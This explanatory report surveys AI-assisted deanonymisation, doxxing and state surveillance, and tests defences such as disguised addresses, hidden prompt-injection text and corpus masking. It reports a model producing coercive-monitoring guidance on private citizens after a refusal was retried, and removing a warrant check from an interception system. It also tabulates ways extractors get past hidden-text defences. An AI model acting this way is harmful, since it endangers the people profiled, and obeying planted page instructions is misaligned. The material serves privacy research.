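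Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants' identities, so the researchers had to judge each match by how well the evidence fitted. They may have accepted some wrong matches, and they cannot count the participants whom better software would have identified. *AgentDoxx* therefore adds 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people, for which the correct identities are known.

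### Search histories and chatbot conversations

Ko and colleagues also studied search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 with users' names replaced. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 that contained repeated searches related to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. An agent with web access identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Once a search history is linked to a name, it can also reveal that person's illness, debt or family trouble.

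The same team gave an agent 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked, and the agent identified one person. Here the researchers could check the answer, because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people they knew.

They had picked both sets for their revealing content, so the success rate of ten in 40 does not apply to ordinary search histories. Ko and colleagues likewise write that their cases show that such identification happens, but not how often.

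Another of their experiments suggests that an agent might identify people without being asked to. They gave models two invented tables of ten rows each, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Only one person appeared in both. The user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 46 of 60 cases and GPT-5 in 8 of 60. Matching rows in two short tables is far easier than searching the web, but in those cases an analyst who had promised to keep the second table anonymous would have accidentally broken that promise.

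### Recognising an author from a single text

All these methods need either a set of candidates or a web search. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) used neither. The researchers gave language models a single unpublished review of a scientific paper and asked who had written it. The best model correctly named the author of 55 per cent of about 15,000 reviews.

The reviews came from a 2020 machine learning conference, and one of the researchers had access to them because he had helped to run its reviewing. 一水 (2026), in *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the five models tested. Claude Opus 5.5 named the reviewer for 48.8 per cent of the reviews, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 did about as well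 on 398 private reviews from other conferences, naming 56 per cent of the authors.

Without web access, a model can recognise a writer only from its training data, and the researchers found that its familiarity with the writer predicted its accuracy. Reviewers at such a conference have usually published in the field they are reviewing, so their subject matter helps identify them as well as their style. Somebody who has written little online should be much harder to recognise. A model that named someone for every review would be wrong almost half the time, and an author angry about a rejected paper might act on a wrong name without checking it.

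The result complicates Lermen and colleagues' reply to another criticism, that the models may have seen the Hacker News and Reddit posts in training, which could have made the tests easier. They replied that giving the models more time to reason improved the results, so memory alone could not explain them. That is a fair answer for the models they used, but a newer model that recognises the writer outright has less need to reason from clues. Leaving out one's employer and home town offers little protection against such a model.

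## Reported cases of harassment and monitoring

These experiments used volunteers, edited accounts or data from people whose names were withheld. Harassers and security services have profiled people who never agreed to it. Evidence of this profiling comes from reporters, security companies, court papers and the AI companies whose models were used in some cases.

Much of the harassment involves doxxing, which means publishing someone's identifying or contact details without consent, usually to expose them to abuse. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, traces the practice to hacker communities in the 1990s. Barnett (2026) points out in *Doxxing Safety Pt I*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that doxxers can often find these details by "legal and accessible means".

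### Doxxing tools that use language models

Users of a far-right imageboard, a forum where people post anonymously, have developed several AI doxxing tools since October 2025, according to Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms*. Open Measures, which sells software for monitoring such forums, first described the tools in a July 2026 investigation. Antipov (2026) reports at least three tools in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта*, a Russian news report on that investigation.

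The developers connected existing language models to databases of leaked account records and to search services, rather than training their own model. A user types in a name or another starting point, and the software looks for email addresses, accounts, locations and IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). The maker of the first tool shared it with other forum members, who tried it on real targets and suggested features. In March 2026 another tool appeared on the forum. Its creator called it a fully autonomous agent and claimed it could produce a complete dossier from a single request.

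Antipov writes that the investigators found finished reports on at least four private people, so someone has used the tools on real targets. Four is only the number of known cases, and the claim of full autonomy comes from the person promoting the tool. People had also mentioned the tools on another forum and in a chat channel, but in September Open Measures still described AI doxxing as largely limited to the imageboard. The company sells to security teams, so it has a commercial interest in such threats.

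Leaked account records usually come already divided into fields, so these tools use the language model mainly to link records rather than extract details. The records are often incomplete or out of date, but Open Measures found forum users combining birthdays from old records with relatives' names and rough locations from IP addresses to identify new targets. Suppose a hacked rowing shop's customer list contains Marta Quill's birthday and an address she left in 2019, and a hacked recipe site has her email address and an IP address from Millford. Neither record contains her current address, but a searcher with both would know which M. Quill to look for and in which town. She could pay a service to remove her details from data brokers' lists, but the leaked copies would remain.

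### Harm from false profiles

Members of the imageboard warned one another that the language models could mix up people or add invented details. The people profiled are still at risk despite these errors, and so is anyone the software confuses with them.

Who is harmed depends on the mistake the tool makes. If it gives the address of another person with the same name, threats arrive at the home of someone who has no idea what he is supposed to have done. Some harassers make false emergency calls to send armed police to a target's home, which endangers whoever lives there. If the address is right but the tool has invented a criminal record, people harass the person for something he never did. If the phone number is wrong, a stranger gets the calls, as has happened when chatbots gave out numbers.

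Harassers also have little reason to check that an address is correct. Unlike a debt collector, who wastes time by visiting the wrong house, someone who posts an address for others to act on loses nothing if it is wrong.

False profiles were common before these tools existed. Morozova, Pawłowska and Gielewska (2025), in *Doxing*, an investigation for the news outlets FRONTSTORY.PL and VSquare, interviewed a Ukrainian battalion commander who had found himself on a Russian website that publishes soldiers' details. The site listed the wrong phone number for him, and some of the photographs showed other people. He was unconcerned, but the number's owner and the people in those photographs had more reason to worry, because the site had linked them to an enemy commander.

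Correcting a false profile can expose a person further. Zotova, Lanchès and colleagues (2025), in *Ticket to Bandera*, studied pro-Russian channels that dox foreigners fighting for Ukraine. Some fighters revealed more about themselves when they tried to correct the doxxers' posts, leaving digital traces that the Russian military could use to hack their phones or target them with artillery. Civilians face a milder version of this problem. If Marta writes that she moved out of Heron Close years ago, she confirms that the harassers have found the right Marta, which gives them a reason to keep looking.

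### Doxxing by volunteers, hackers and states

These two investigations are part of one project run with the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague. They describe a doxxing network that relies heavily on people. One of its websites looks like Wikipedia and has profiles of hundreds of people around the world who have supported Ukraine. Most of the Polish entries are volunteers, journalists and politicians. The mayors of Warsaw, Prague, Bratislava and Budapest are also listed, apparently because they visited Kyiv. Morozova and colleagues found that most of the information came from open sources, mainly social media, and that volunteers on the messaging service Telegram probably did the searching. Their closed chat room has more than 5,000 participants.

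Some of the people listed had noticed no effect, and several heard about their profiles from the reporters. The Bratislava mayor's office knew of no security incident that it could connect with his profile. A regional councillor in Poland had just received an obscene phone call from someone with a Russian accent, but she had also received death threats when she was a member of parliament, so the profile may not explain the call.

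The wife of a missing Ukrainian soldier found his photograph on Facebook, with a caption in Russian saying that he was wanted, and wrote to the stranger who had posted it. A week later, her six-year-old son received threats in Russian on his phone. Another missing soldier's wife entered his name, date of birth and last contact on a website that promised to tell her if news came in. Nobody ever contacted her, but the site published his photograph and personal information. The site didn't need extraction software because she had filled in the fields herself.

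Other doxxers have used official or stolen records. In 2021 an anonymous Telegram channel published the phone numbers and photographs of Polish border guards, mixed with a lot of false information. Prosecutors concluded that the details came from the guards' old visa applications, and a Polish government committee identified the channel as a Belarusian intelligence operation. The prosecutors closed the case in February 2025 without finding the culprits. Zotova and colleagues also write that in 2015 the Islamic State released at least 19 "kill lists" of Americans and Europeans, with details obtained mainly by hacking. Investigators linked at least two foiled plots in the United States to those lists.

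The June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers show that a killer may need little technology to find victims. A gunman went to the homes of two state legislators at night, killing Representative Melissa Hortman and her husband and wounding Senator John Hoffman and his wife. An FBI agent's affidavit, filed in federal court, described notebooks belonging to the man whom prosecutors charged. They contained the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name. They also listed people-search sites, which sell lookups by name and which anyone could have used without a language model. The list does not prove which site, if any, supplied a particular address.

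### How common doxxing is

Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues made the first quantitative study of doxxing, in 2017. They built a detector for doxxing posts and ran it on more than 1.7 million text files, collected over about 13 weeks from websites where doxxers often publish. About 5,000 of the files, or roughly 0.3 per cent, were doxxing posts. They targeted men more often than women. This may reflect whom the users of those sites quarrel with more than it reflects doxxing in general, because the study would miss private disclosures, such as an abusive former partner sending a woman's address to her new colleagues.

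Have I Been Pwned, which tells people whether their details have appeared in data breaches, reports that somebody copied 435,000 email addresses from a doxxing website in January 2025. This figure gives only a rough idea of how many people were doxxed on the site, because one post can list several email addresses for the same person and more for their relatives, while a post with only a street address and a phone number adds nothing to the total.

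Neither figure can be turned into the share of a population that has experienced doxxing. Estimating that would take a survey of a random sample, and the answers would depend on how the question was worded. Barnett defines doxxing as deliberate disclosure meant to bully, harass or intimidate, so a question using that definition would require respondents to judge the other person's intent. Asking "Has anyone ever posted your home address online without your permission?" avoids this problem, but would also count a friend who put a party invitation on a public page. People who never discovered the post would answer no to either question, as some of the Europeans profiled on the pro-Russian site would have done before reporters called them.

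### Monitoring by companies and governments

Unlike doxxing, monitoring usually involves a profile that the person who compiles it keeps private, so the target may never learn of it. Most of what is known about monitoring comes from companies that sell monitoring tools or from AI companies that examined their customers' activity.

One developer sells a tool for searching people's YouTube comments. In 2025 the developer added AI summaries with guesses about a commenter, such as where they live. The developer says these summaries give investigators a starting point without having to read what may be thousands of comments. The developer seems to have vetted customers lightly. When asked for an example of someone losing access, the developer mentioned a client who had signed up with a temporary email address and then ignored a question about why they wanted the tool.

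Other developers have used chatbots to help build such tools. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that the company banned. The operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for software that would collect posts from X, Facebook, Reddit and other sites, and one of them used it to debug code that appeared to run the software. According to the pitches, the software looked for calls to attend human rights demonstrations and sent its findings to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies and agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify these claims, which came from people trying to sell the software. The code mostly relied on a small open-weight model from Meta, so the software could have kept running without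 access to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported more accounts of this kind. The users typically wanted help designing or promoting a monitoring tool rather than running one. One asked for a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs whom the authorities considered high-risk. Another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia, but the model returned only public information, which did not include the organisers' identities. OpenAI calls these findings a "limited snapshot".

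Banned accounts were still asking for help with monitoring systems in 2026, according to OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026). Some requests were for very simple extraction. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators of an influence campaign had ChatGPT pull usernames out of text and add the start of a web address to each one, which a regular expression could have done.

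The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) go further, because the operators gave Claude material about real people and asked for profiles. The company says it disrupted these surveillance operations between January and July 2026. They include the following:

- An account that Anthropic links to a commercial surveillance vendor submitted social media posts in batches of about 25. Claude returned each poster's location, demographic group and political leaning, with confidence ratings.
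- An Iranian security organisation, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.
- An operator working in Chinese turned messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups into profiles of people in Syria who might be open to recruitment. The profiles noted money trouble and separation from family, and the operator singled out people with relatives in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could put under pressure.
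- A user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a report on potential troublemakers. Claude refused, but after another attempt it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning or close monitoring.

The first of these is the kind of attribute inference that Staab, Vero and colleagues tested on Reddit posts in 2023, now built into a product. Anthropic detected the system during its pilot and found no sign that the vendor had used its later stages on real targets.

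Another Chinese operation compiled dossiers on religious figures across Asia, from Catholic cardinals to private citizens. Each dossier followed a template with a space for scandals and other leverage. Anthropic reports that the work once required many teams of analysts, and that a single office was using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

These reports are a poor guide to which governments and companies do the most monitoring. An AI company can describe only its own users, and it mainly reports those who break its rules. The reports would not include an employer that screens job applicants' public posts with licensed software, or a government that openly runs its own programme. In March 2025, for example, senior American officials described an AI-assisted review of foreign students' social media accounts, meant to find supposed supporters of Hamas and revoke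 their visas.

Anthropic also has only low confidence that the operator who profiled people in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. It describes its cases as "the most notable and novel" it has found, not as typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how often people use Claude for surveillance. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), researchers at Citizen Lab, a digital rights group at the University of Toronto, say the company's findings do not show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack.

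### How much AI adds

Many privacy advocates think the main problem is that somebody has usually already collected the victim's address and put it up for sale or leaked it, and the AI only retrieves it. In *Dear Chatbots*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center after a chatbot gave out home addresses, Sherman (2026) calls the result "data broker-driven doxxing". If they are right, closing the data brokers would help much more than removing every language model, which would leave most victims as easy to find as before.

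The harassment cases mostly support this view:

| Case | Where the details came from | How people gathered them |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State lists, 2015 | mainly hacked records | hacking |
| Polish border guards, 2021 | old visa applications | probably a state intelligence service |
| Profiles of Ukraine's supporters, from 2022 | mainly social media | probably volunteers |
| Minnesota attacks, 2025 | people-search sites listed in notebooks | no AI needed |
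| Imageboard tools, 2025–26 | leaked account records | language models linked to databases |

Only the profiles of Ukraine's supporters came mainly from public posts, and volunteers could read those themselves. Even the AI tools on the imageboard drew on leaks. But the table shows cases that attracted attention rather than a random sample, and harassers can combine public text with data from brokers and leaks. A people-search site might sell the addresses of 30 people named Daniel Marsh, and a harasser might need a forum post about a bad knee and a new job in Millford to tell which of the 30 is the target.

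The best evidence that AI adds to the risk comes from an experiment rather than a reported case. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compiles dossiers on people from public online sources. They asked it intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts. It matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. Volunteers who read dossiers about themselves rated them highly accurate.

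Some of the findings were not in any database that a broker could have sold. One volunteer's family used an email domain made up of their street's initials and house number, and the agent worked out the address from it. In another case, the agent dated the start of a volunteer's relationship to 2017, although their previous relationship had lasted until 2019. The volunteer confirmed an affair that they had thought was well hidden. Each date was harmless on its own, but together they pointed to the affair, which illustrates Solove's point about aggregation.

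Paleka and colleagues say that the agent makes such discoveries only occasionally. The volunteers estimated that a person would have needed 30 hours to compile a typical dossier, but they were guessing, they already knew the answers, and nobody timed the work. The comparison with professional investigators is stronger evidence. By that comparison, the agent could do a $1,800 investigation for about $100. Hardly anyone would pay $1,800 to investigate a neighbour over a parking dispute.

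Cheaper labour matters less to the pro-Russian network, which already has thousands of unpaid volunteers and targets people they are willing to spend evenings on. Governments fall somewhere between the network and those with little labour. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios for *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The targets in Anthropic's cases were largely the dissidents, exiles and minorities that the same governments had pursued for years. But an office that can run thousands of investigations a month can also investigate less prominent members of those groups, and the dossiers on religious figures did include private citizens.

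AI may also contribute to harassment and monitoring in ways unrelated to finding identifiers. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to write most of the software for a national system that intercepts calls and messages on about 25 million SIM cards. The system uses information from phone companies, not public text, and can write a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed a step that required a warrant. In the February 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI observes that the people it bans typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

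The use of AI in such operations will probably get harder to count, because no company sees what people do with open models. The Malian system now runs on the government's own computers with other models, so banning the consultant had no effect on it. Klein told Axios that other users had moved to open models once Anthropic's safeguards got in their way.

Doxxing posts would be easier to study, because harassers publish them. Researchers could repeat the 2017 count on posts from before and after October 2025, and trace a sample of the home addresses to brokers, leaks or ordinary web pages. A rise in addresses from ordinary web pages would suggest that text extraction had begun to contribute to doxxing. But the researchers would have to look up thousands of victims' addresses again, and they could not tell whether a person or a program had originally found them.

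## Tests of hiding and redacting identifiers

People who publish an email address or phone number usually want it to reach readers but not harvesters. They can disguise it on the page, add hidden text that misleads language models, or ask crawlers not to visit the page. The makers of large text collections can also mask identifiers in them before release.

### Disguised email addresses

The simplest disguise replaces symbols with words, as in "marta.quill AT example DOT org". A page can also replace the owner's name with a placeholder, as in "firstname.lastname@example.org", put the address behind a link labelled "Contact me", or show it as an image. Liu and colleagues applied these disguises to their 100 invented home pages, and also tried hidden text that gives a false address. The table shows the percentage of email addresses that three extractors got right:

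| Protection | GPT-4 | Regular expressions | spaCy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| "AT" and "DOT" | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Link | 99 | 100 | 95 |
| Placeholder for the name | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| Image | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden false answer | 0 | 99 | 94 |
| Hidden false answer and placeholder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding an address behind a link gave almost no protection, because the address is still in the page's code. Writing out "AT" and "DOT" protects less than the zeros suggest, since a programmer could write a second pattern to match them in a few minutes.

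The results were similar on real pages. The researchers collected the pages of 100 professors. GPT-4 missed one address among the 34 professors who wrote symbols as words, none among the 34 who used links and one among the five who used placeholders.

Putting an identifier in an image hides it from software that reads only text, but many language models can now read images. GPT-4 read 96 per cent of the email addresses in images and 68 per cent of the phone numbers. Google's Gemini Pro read 71 per cent of the email addresses and 91 per cent of the phone numbers. Both versions date from 2023, and newer models probably read images better.

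Disguises also inconvenience readers. Someone who wants to write to "marta.quill AT example DOT org" has to retype the address. Readers can't copy and paste a phone number from a plain image, although Liu and colleagues count images as having no effect on normal users. Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, need a text description of the image, but including the number in that description exposes it to harvesters again.

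### Hidden text that gives a false answer

Prompt injection means placing text in a document that a language model reads as an instruction. Attackers use it to take control of other people's AI tools, but Liu and colleagues used it to protect the owner of a page. Next to the owner's real details, they wrote that the details on the page were fake and gave the model false ones. This text was the same colour as the background, and readers could neither see nor select it.

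GPT-4's score fell to zero for all eight kinds of personal detail. Both parts of the hidden text were necessary, because extraction still worked well when the researchers used only the instruction or only the false details. The hidden text was less effective against some other models. Flan-UL2, a free model from Google, still extracted 54 per cent of email addresses and scored 69 per cent for names.

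The hidden instructions had almost no effect on regular expressions, which only match character patterns. Combining the hidden instructions with a placeholder defeated every method in the test, but placeholders work only for email addresses that contain the owner's name. Pattern matching could still extract a phone number from the same page.

The hidden text can also mislead people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that screen readers may read it aloud. A blind visitor would then hear a false phone number described as the real one. A rower who asked a chatbot for the club's number could also get the false one.

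False details may also belong to a real person. The false email address in the experiment used a real university's domain, so messages to it could have reached a stranger. Page owners can avoid this by using a domain reserved for examples, such as example.org, but a harvester could easily discard all addresses at those domains.

### Extractors that adapt

Liu and colleagues then changed the extractor to resist the hidden text. They used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and tried one change at a time. These are some of its scores on the protected pages, in per cent:

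| Change to the extractor | Email address | Phone number | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in the page | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Paraphrase the page first | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Repeat the request after the page | 21 | 12 | 27 |
| Break words into unusual tokens | 22 | 20 | 29 |
| Mark off the page with random characters | 48 | 36 | 38 |

The researchers conclude that adapting has limited effect, citing the 22 per cent of email addresses recovered by breaking up words. But marking off the page with random characters recovered more than twice as many, and a harvester who lost half the addresses would still have a long list. The model also still scored 99 per cent on unprotected pages.

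Liu and colleagues did not test software that detects hidden text. They argued that even an extractor that detected an injection on a page could not tell the real details from the false ones. But a web browser shows readers only the real details, so a harvester could take a screenshot of each page and give it to a model that reads images. The researchers acknowledged this weakness and suggested misleading such models with changes to the page that people cannot see, but they did not test the idea.

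Software can also look for hidden text in a page's code. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) loaded pages in an automated browser and checked for text that was too small, outside the visible area, covered by something else or too close in colour to the background. A harvester could delete such text before extraction.

### Hidden text and newer models

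Developers have since trained their models to resist prompt injection, which could stop it from working as a defence. *PIIGuard* (Liu, Zha and Chen, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 synthetic news pages, each with a reporter's name, phone number, email address and postal address. The pages also had hidden text asking the model to leave these details out, and software repeatedly reworded this text to find the versions that worked best.

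When the researchers gave the models the page's code directly, the hidden text protected at least 97 per cent of the details. They then put the pages online and had two of the models open them with their own browsing tools. The table shows the percentage of details missing from the answers:

| Position of the hidden text | GPT-5.4 nano: code | GPT-5.4 nano: browsing | Claude Haiku 4.5: code | Claude Haiku 4.5: browsing |
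|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden text | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Footer | 97 | 76.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Metadata | 100 | 6.3 | 99.5 | 12 |

Text in the metadata, the part of the code that describes the page, failed almost completely online, probably because the browsing tools removed it before the model read the page. The club's webmaster could find this out only by testing each assistant, and an update to a browsing tool could disable protection that had been working.

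The defence was also much weaker when GPT-5.4 mini cleaned the page before GPT-5.4 nano read it. Although the researchers had optimised the hidden text to survive cleaning, it protected between 10.5 and 86 per cent of the details, depending on its position and the cleaning instructions. Cleaning adds one call to a cheap model per page.

Liu, Zha and Chen suggest that the defence gets stronger as models improve, because better models follow embedded instructions more reliably. In their test on live pages with a protected footer, GPT-5.4 mini left out 99.5 per cent of the details, while the smaller nano left out 76.5 per cent. But this compares only two models from one developer, and developers are trying to make their models ignore such instructions.

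Several studies suggest that they are succeeding:

- In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a public competition with 464 participants, attacks on 13 models succeeded between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of the time.
- According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for less than 1 per cent of attacks reused from such a competition. More capable attackers still got through much more often.
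- *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) gave five current models 43 hidden instructions found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Four of the models never carried out any of them.

These studies mostly tested attempts to make a model do something harmful, whereas a request to leave out a reporter's phone number is easy to mistake for a reasonable privacy notice. It also seems to matter that the request concerns the same subject as the user's question. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), GPT-5.5 used a hidden goal in 54 per cent of cases where the goal was close to the user's request. The low success rates of attacks therefore don't show that protective text has stopped working.

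A model that resists the hidden text may still fail to extract anything. In the GitHub study, Claude Opus returned no answer in 22 of 43 cases. A missing answer is as bad for a harvester as a false one, though the harvester can switch to another model.

Some websites already use hidden text in this way. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, along with results from two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They found 2,141 injections meant to protect personal information, on 1,501 hosts. They also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing a sample of all the injections they found, whatever their purpose. Small models followed the injected instruction in 4.2 per cent of runs and commercial models in 0.6 per cent.

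The models followed injected instructions most often when they received plain text, because removing a page's code also removes the signs that a passage was hidden. Harvesters who strip out code to save tokens would therefore make hidden text more effective. But more than half of the affected pages had injected instructions in their HTTP headers, technical information sent before the page. Harvesters who keep only the page's text would discard these without noticing.

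Hidden text is most useful against someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about one person, because that user doesn't control how the chatbot reads the page. It offers little protection against a harvester who can take screenshots, clean the pages or fall back on regular expressions. *Out of Sight* (2026) proposes a different defence, which targets the step where an AI agent compresses a long page to fit its memory. The defence reduced accuracy by 59.7 per cent in tests with real agents, but a short contact page may need no compression.

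### Crawler exclusion files and rate limits

A robots.txt file protects personal details only if crawlers read and obey it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes a test of whether they do. The researchers built two websites, one with a file that barred all crawlers and one with a file that barred AI crawlers by name, and recorded visits for six months.

The large AI companies' training crawlers have a fairly good record of obeying robots.txt files. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a study in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed them. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes a small test in which seven AI crawlers visited a site, and the six that had promised to obey did so.

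Other software complies less. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports earlier findings that scrapers comply less as the rules get stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely check the file at all. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) cites widespread violations by crawlers connected to language models, and reports that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, saw the AI search company Perplexity get around the files by disguising its crawler. Some apparent violations may come from impostors, because any scraper can give a well-known crawler's name. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) attributes part of the non-compliance in one study to such impostors.

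A harvester collecting phone numbers for fraud has no reason to obey a robots.txt file. The file may even help the harvester, because anyone can read it. If a rowing club uses it to ask crawlers to avoid a page called "members-contact-list", harvesters can see where to look.

Many website owners have nonetheless tightened their rules. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text in major training collections covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost none to over 5 per cent. For text from the most actively maintained sites, it rose to more than a quarter. Restrictions can reduce a small site's traffic if they make it harder to find through search.

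Websites can enforce limits on crawling instead of requesting them, for example by blocking known crawlers or restricting how many pages each visitor can open. *Whose Agent Are You?* reports that only 2 per cent of the 10,000 most popular sites actively block AI crawlers.

Rate limits protect large sites better than small ones. Suppose a site allows one page per second from each IP address. Copying 10 million profiles would take about 116 days from one IP address, but less than three hours from 1,000. Copying a staff directory of 600 pages would take ten minutes from one IP address. A stalker who wants one person's page needs only one request. Harvesters can also avoid the limit by downloading Common Crawl's copy of the site.

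AI search makes limits harder to apply. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* found that search agents reuse a processed page across users' accounts, so a site may record one visit when many people have received its contents.

### Masking rules for training collections

The makers of training collections cannot rely on website owners to disguise anything, so some mask identifiers themselves. The rules for four well-known collections differ considerably:

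| Collection | What its makers mask | What they leave in |
|---|---|---|
| ROOTS (2022) | email addresses, social media handles, IP addresses and long numbers, including phone numbers, in its web crawl portion | names, street addresses |
| StarCoder's training data (2023) | names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses | phone numbers, street addresses |
| Dolma (2024) | email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses | names, street addresses |
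| FineWeb (2024) | email addresses and public IP addresses | names, phone numbers, street addresses |

ROOTS, Dolma and FineWeb use regular expressions to find identifiers, which need little enough computation to run on billions of pages. StarCoder, a model for writing computer code, needed a detector that could recognise names and passwords in code. Its makers trained one on 12,000 files that paid workers had labelled.

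The gaps are partly deliberate. FineWeb's developers left phone numbers in because the patterns that detect them also match too many other numbers. The same problem inflated early counts in the Pile. Names are even harder to redact, because masking every name would protect Marta Quill but also prevent a model trained on the text from learning who wrote *Hamlet*.

FineWeb's rules would remove only Marta's email address from the notice in the club newsletter. Her name, her street address and her brother's phone number would remain, and the words "ring her brother Tom on" would still show whose number it was.

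Dolma's pipeline masks identifiers in documents that contain five or fewer and deletes documents that contain more. Deletion suits lists like those that Subramani and colleagues found in C4, which matched thousands of phone numbers to names. It has no effect on a list that gives only names and street addresses, because the pipeline's search patterns cover neither.

Masking mainly limits what a model can memorise. It does little to stop extraction, because anyone can download the unmasked pages from Common Crawl. FineWeb also records each page's web address, so a reader who finds a masked email address can often look up the original.

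### Why a single miss matters

As with the names in police reports, a redactor has to find every mention of a person, while a harvester needs only one. Suppose a redaction tool has a recall of 97 per cent and its errors are independent. If a file mentions a patient ten times, the chance that the tool hides every mention is:

0.97<sup>10</sup> = 0.74

About one patient in four would therefore still be named somewhere in their file. Now suppose a harvester has a much worse detector, with a recall of only 60 per cent, and that three pages each mention a person once. The chance of finding at least one mention is:

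1 − 0.40<sup>3</sup> = 0.94

The better detector thus fails more often at its task than the worse one does.

Recall depends heavily on the kind of text. OpenAI's Privacy Filter had a recall of 98.1 per cent on the corrected version of its main benchmark, but 79.5 per cent on the SPY legal and medical questions before further training. If those rates applied independently to each mention of a name, the filter would hide every mention of 83 per cent of people named ten times in the benchmark text, but only 10 per cent of those named ten times in the SPY questions.

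Real errors are correlated, so a detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again. If it always caught either all of a person's mentions or none, it would completely hide 97 per cent of people, compared with 74 per cent if errors were independent, but the other 3 per cent would have every mention left visible. In that case, the harvester's success rate would fall from 94 to 60 per cent.

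After finding a name such as "Quill" once, redaction software can search the file for every other "Quill" and mask those too, so a single detection may be enough. This works well for distinctive surnames and exact copies of a phone number, but badly for a patient called Rose or Mark, whose name is also an ordinary word. It also misses nicknames and misspellings.

### Identifying people in redacted text

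Even perfect redaction may not hide a person, as the tests on forum accounts and on Anthropic's redacted interviews showed.

In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues tested how much someone could learn from sanitised records. Their simulated attacker knows a few facts about a person, looks for the record that best matches those facts, and reads the rest of it. For example, a hospital might remove Marta's name from a note saying that she rows before work, slipped on an icy jetty and drinks heavily. Another member of her rowing club who knew about the fall could use what they know to find the note and learn about her drinking.

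By this measure, a commercial tool from Microsoft failed to protect 74 per cent of the information in MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. This does not mean that an attacker could identify 74 per cent of real patients. Exam writers invented the patients and included many distinctive symptoms in each description, and the attacker starts with facts taken from the record. The tool is also designed to remove only identifiers, so it leaves most of the medical information in place.

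People who know the patient, such as relatives, colleagues and neighbours, could still realistically carry out the attack. Deleting the references to the jetty and the rowing would make the note harder to match, but a researcher studying winter injuries would lose information they needed.

### Rewriting text with language models

Language models can also rewrite a text to remove clues that a redaction tool would leave in. In *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, a 2025 conference paper, Staab, Vero and colleagues had one model guess the writer's attributes and explain which phrases revealed them. A model then rewrote those phrases, and the process repeated. Suppose Marta writes "The number 9 was late again, so I walked up from the fish market." The first model might use the tram line and the market to guess her neighbourhood. The rewritten post might say "My transport was late,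 so I walked home."

The researchers found that this rewriting protected privacy better than commercial anonymisation tools and kept the text more useful. A tool that masks every place name can leave sentences full of gaps, whereas a rewritten sentence still reads naturally. But usefulness depends on the reader. Marta's friends would understand the new version, while a transport planner couldn't use it to count complaints about the number 9.

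Sending private text to a company's model to be anonymized creates another privacy risk. In *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) trained small models to anonymize text without relying on an outside model. On synthetic comments, models with 8 billion parameters, which can run on a good home computer, balanced privacy and usefulness about as well as GPT-4.

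Both methods measure privacy by what a particular model can infer from the rewritten text. A later model may find clues in the published text that the first one missed. Writing style is one possible clue, since models can recognise some authors from a single review. But those reviews were unedited, so the result does not show whether rewriting would have hidden their authors.

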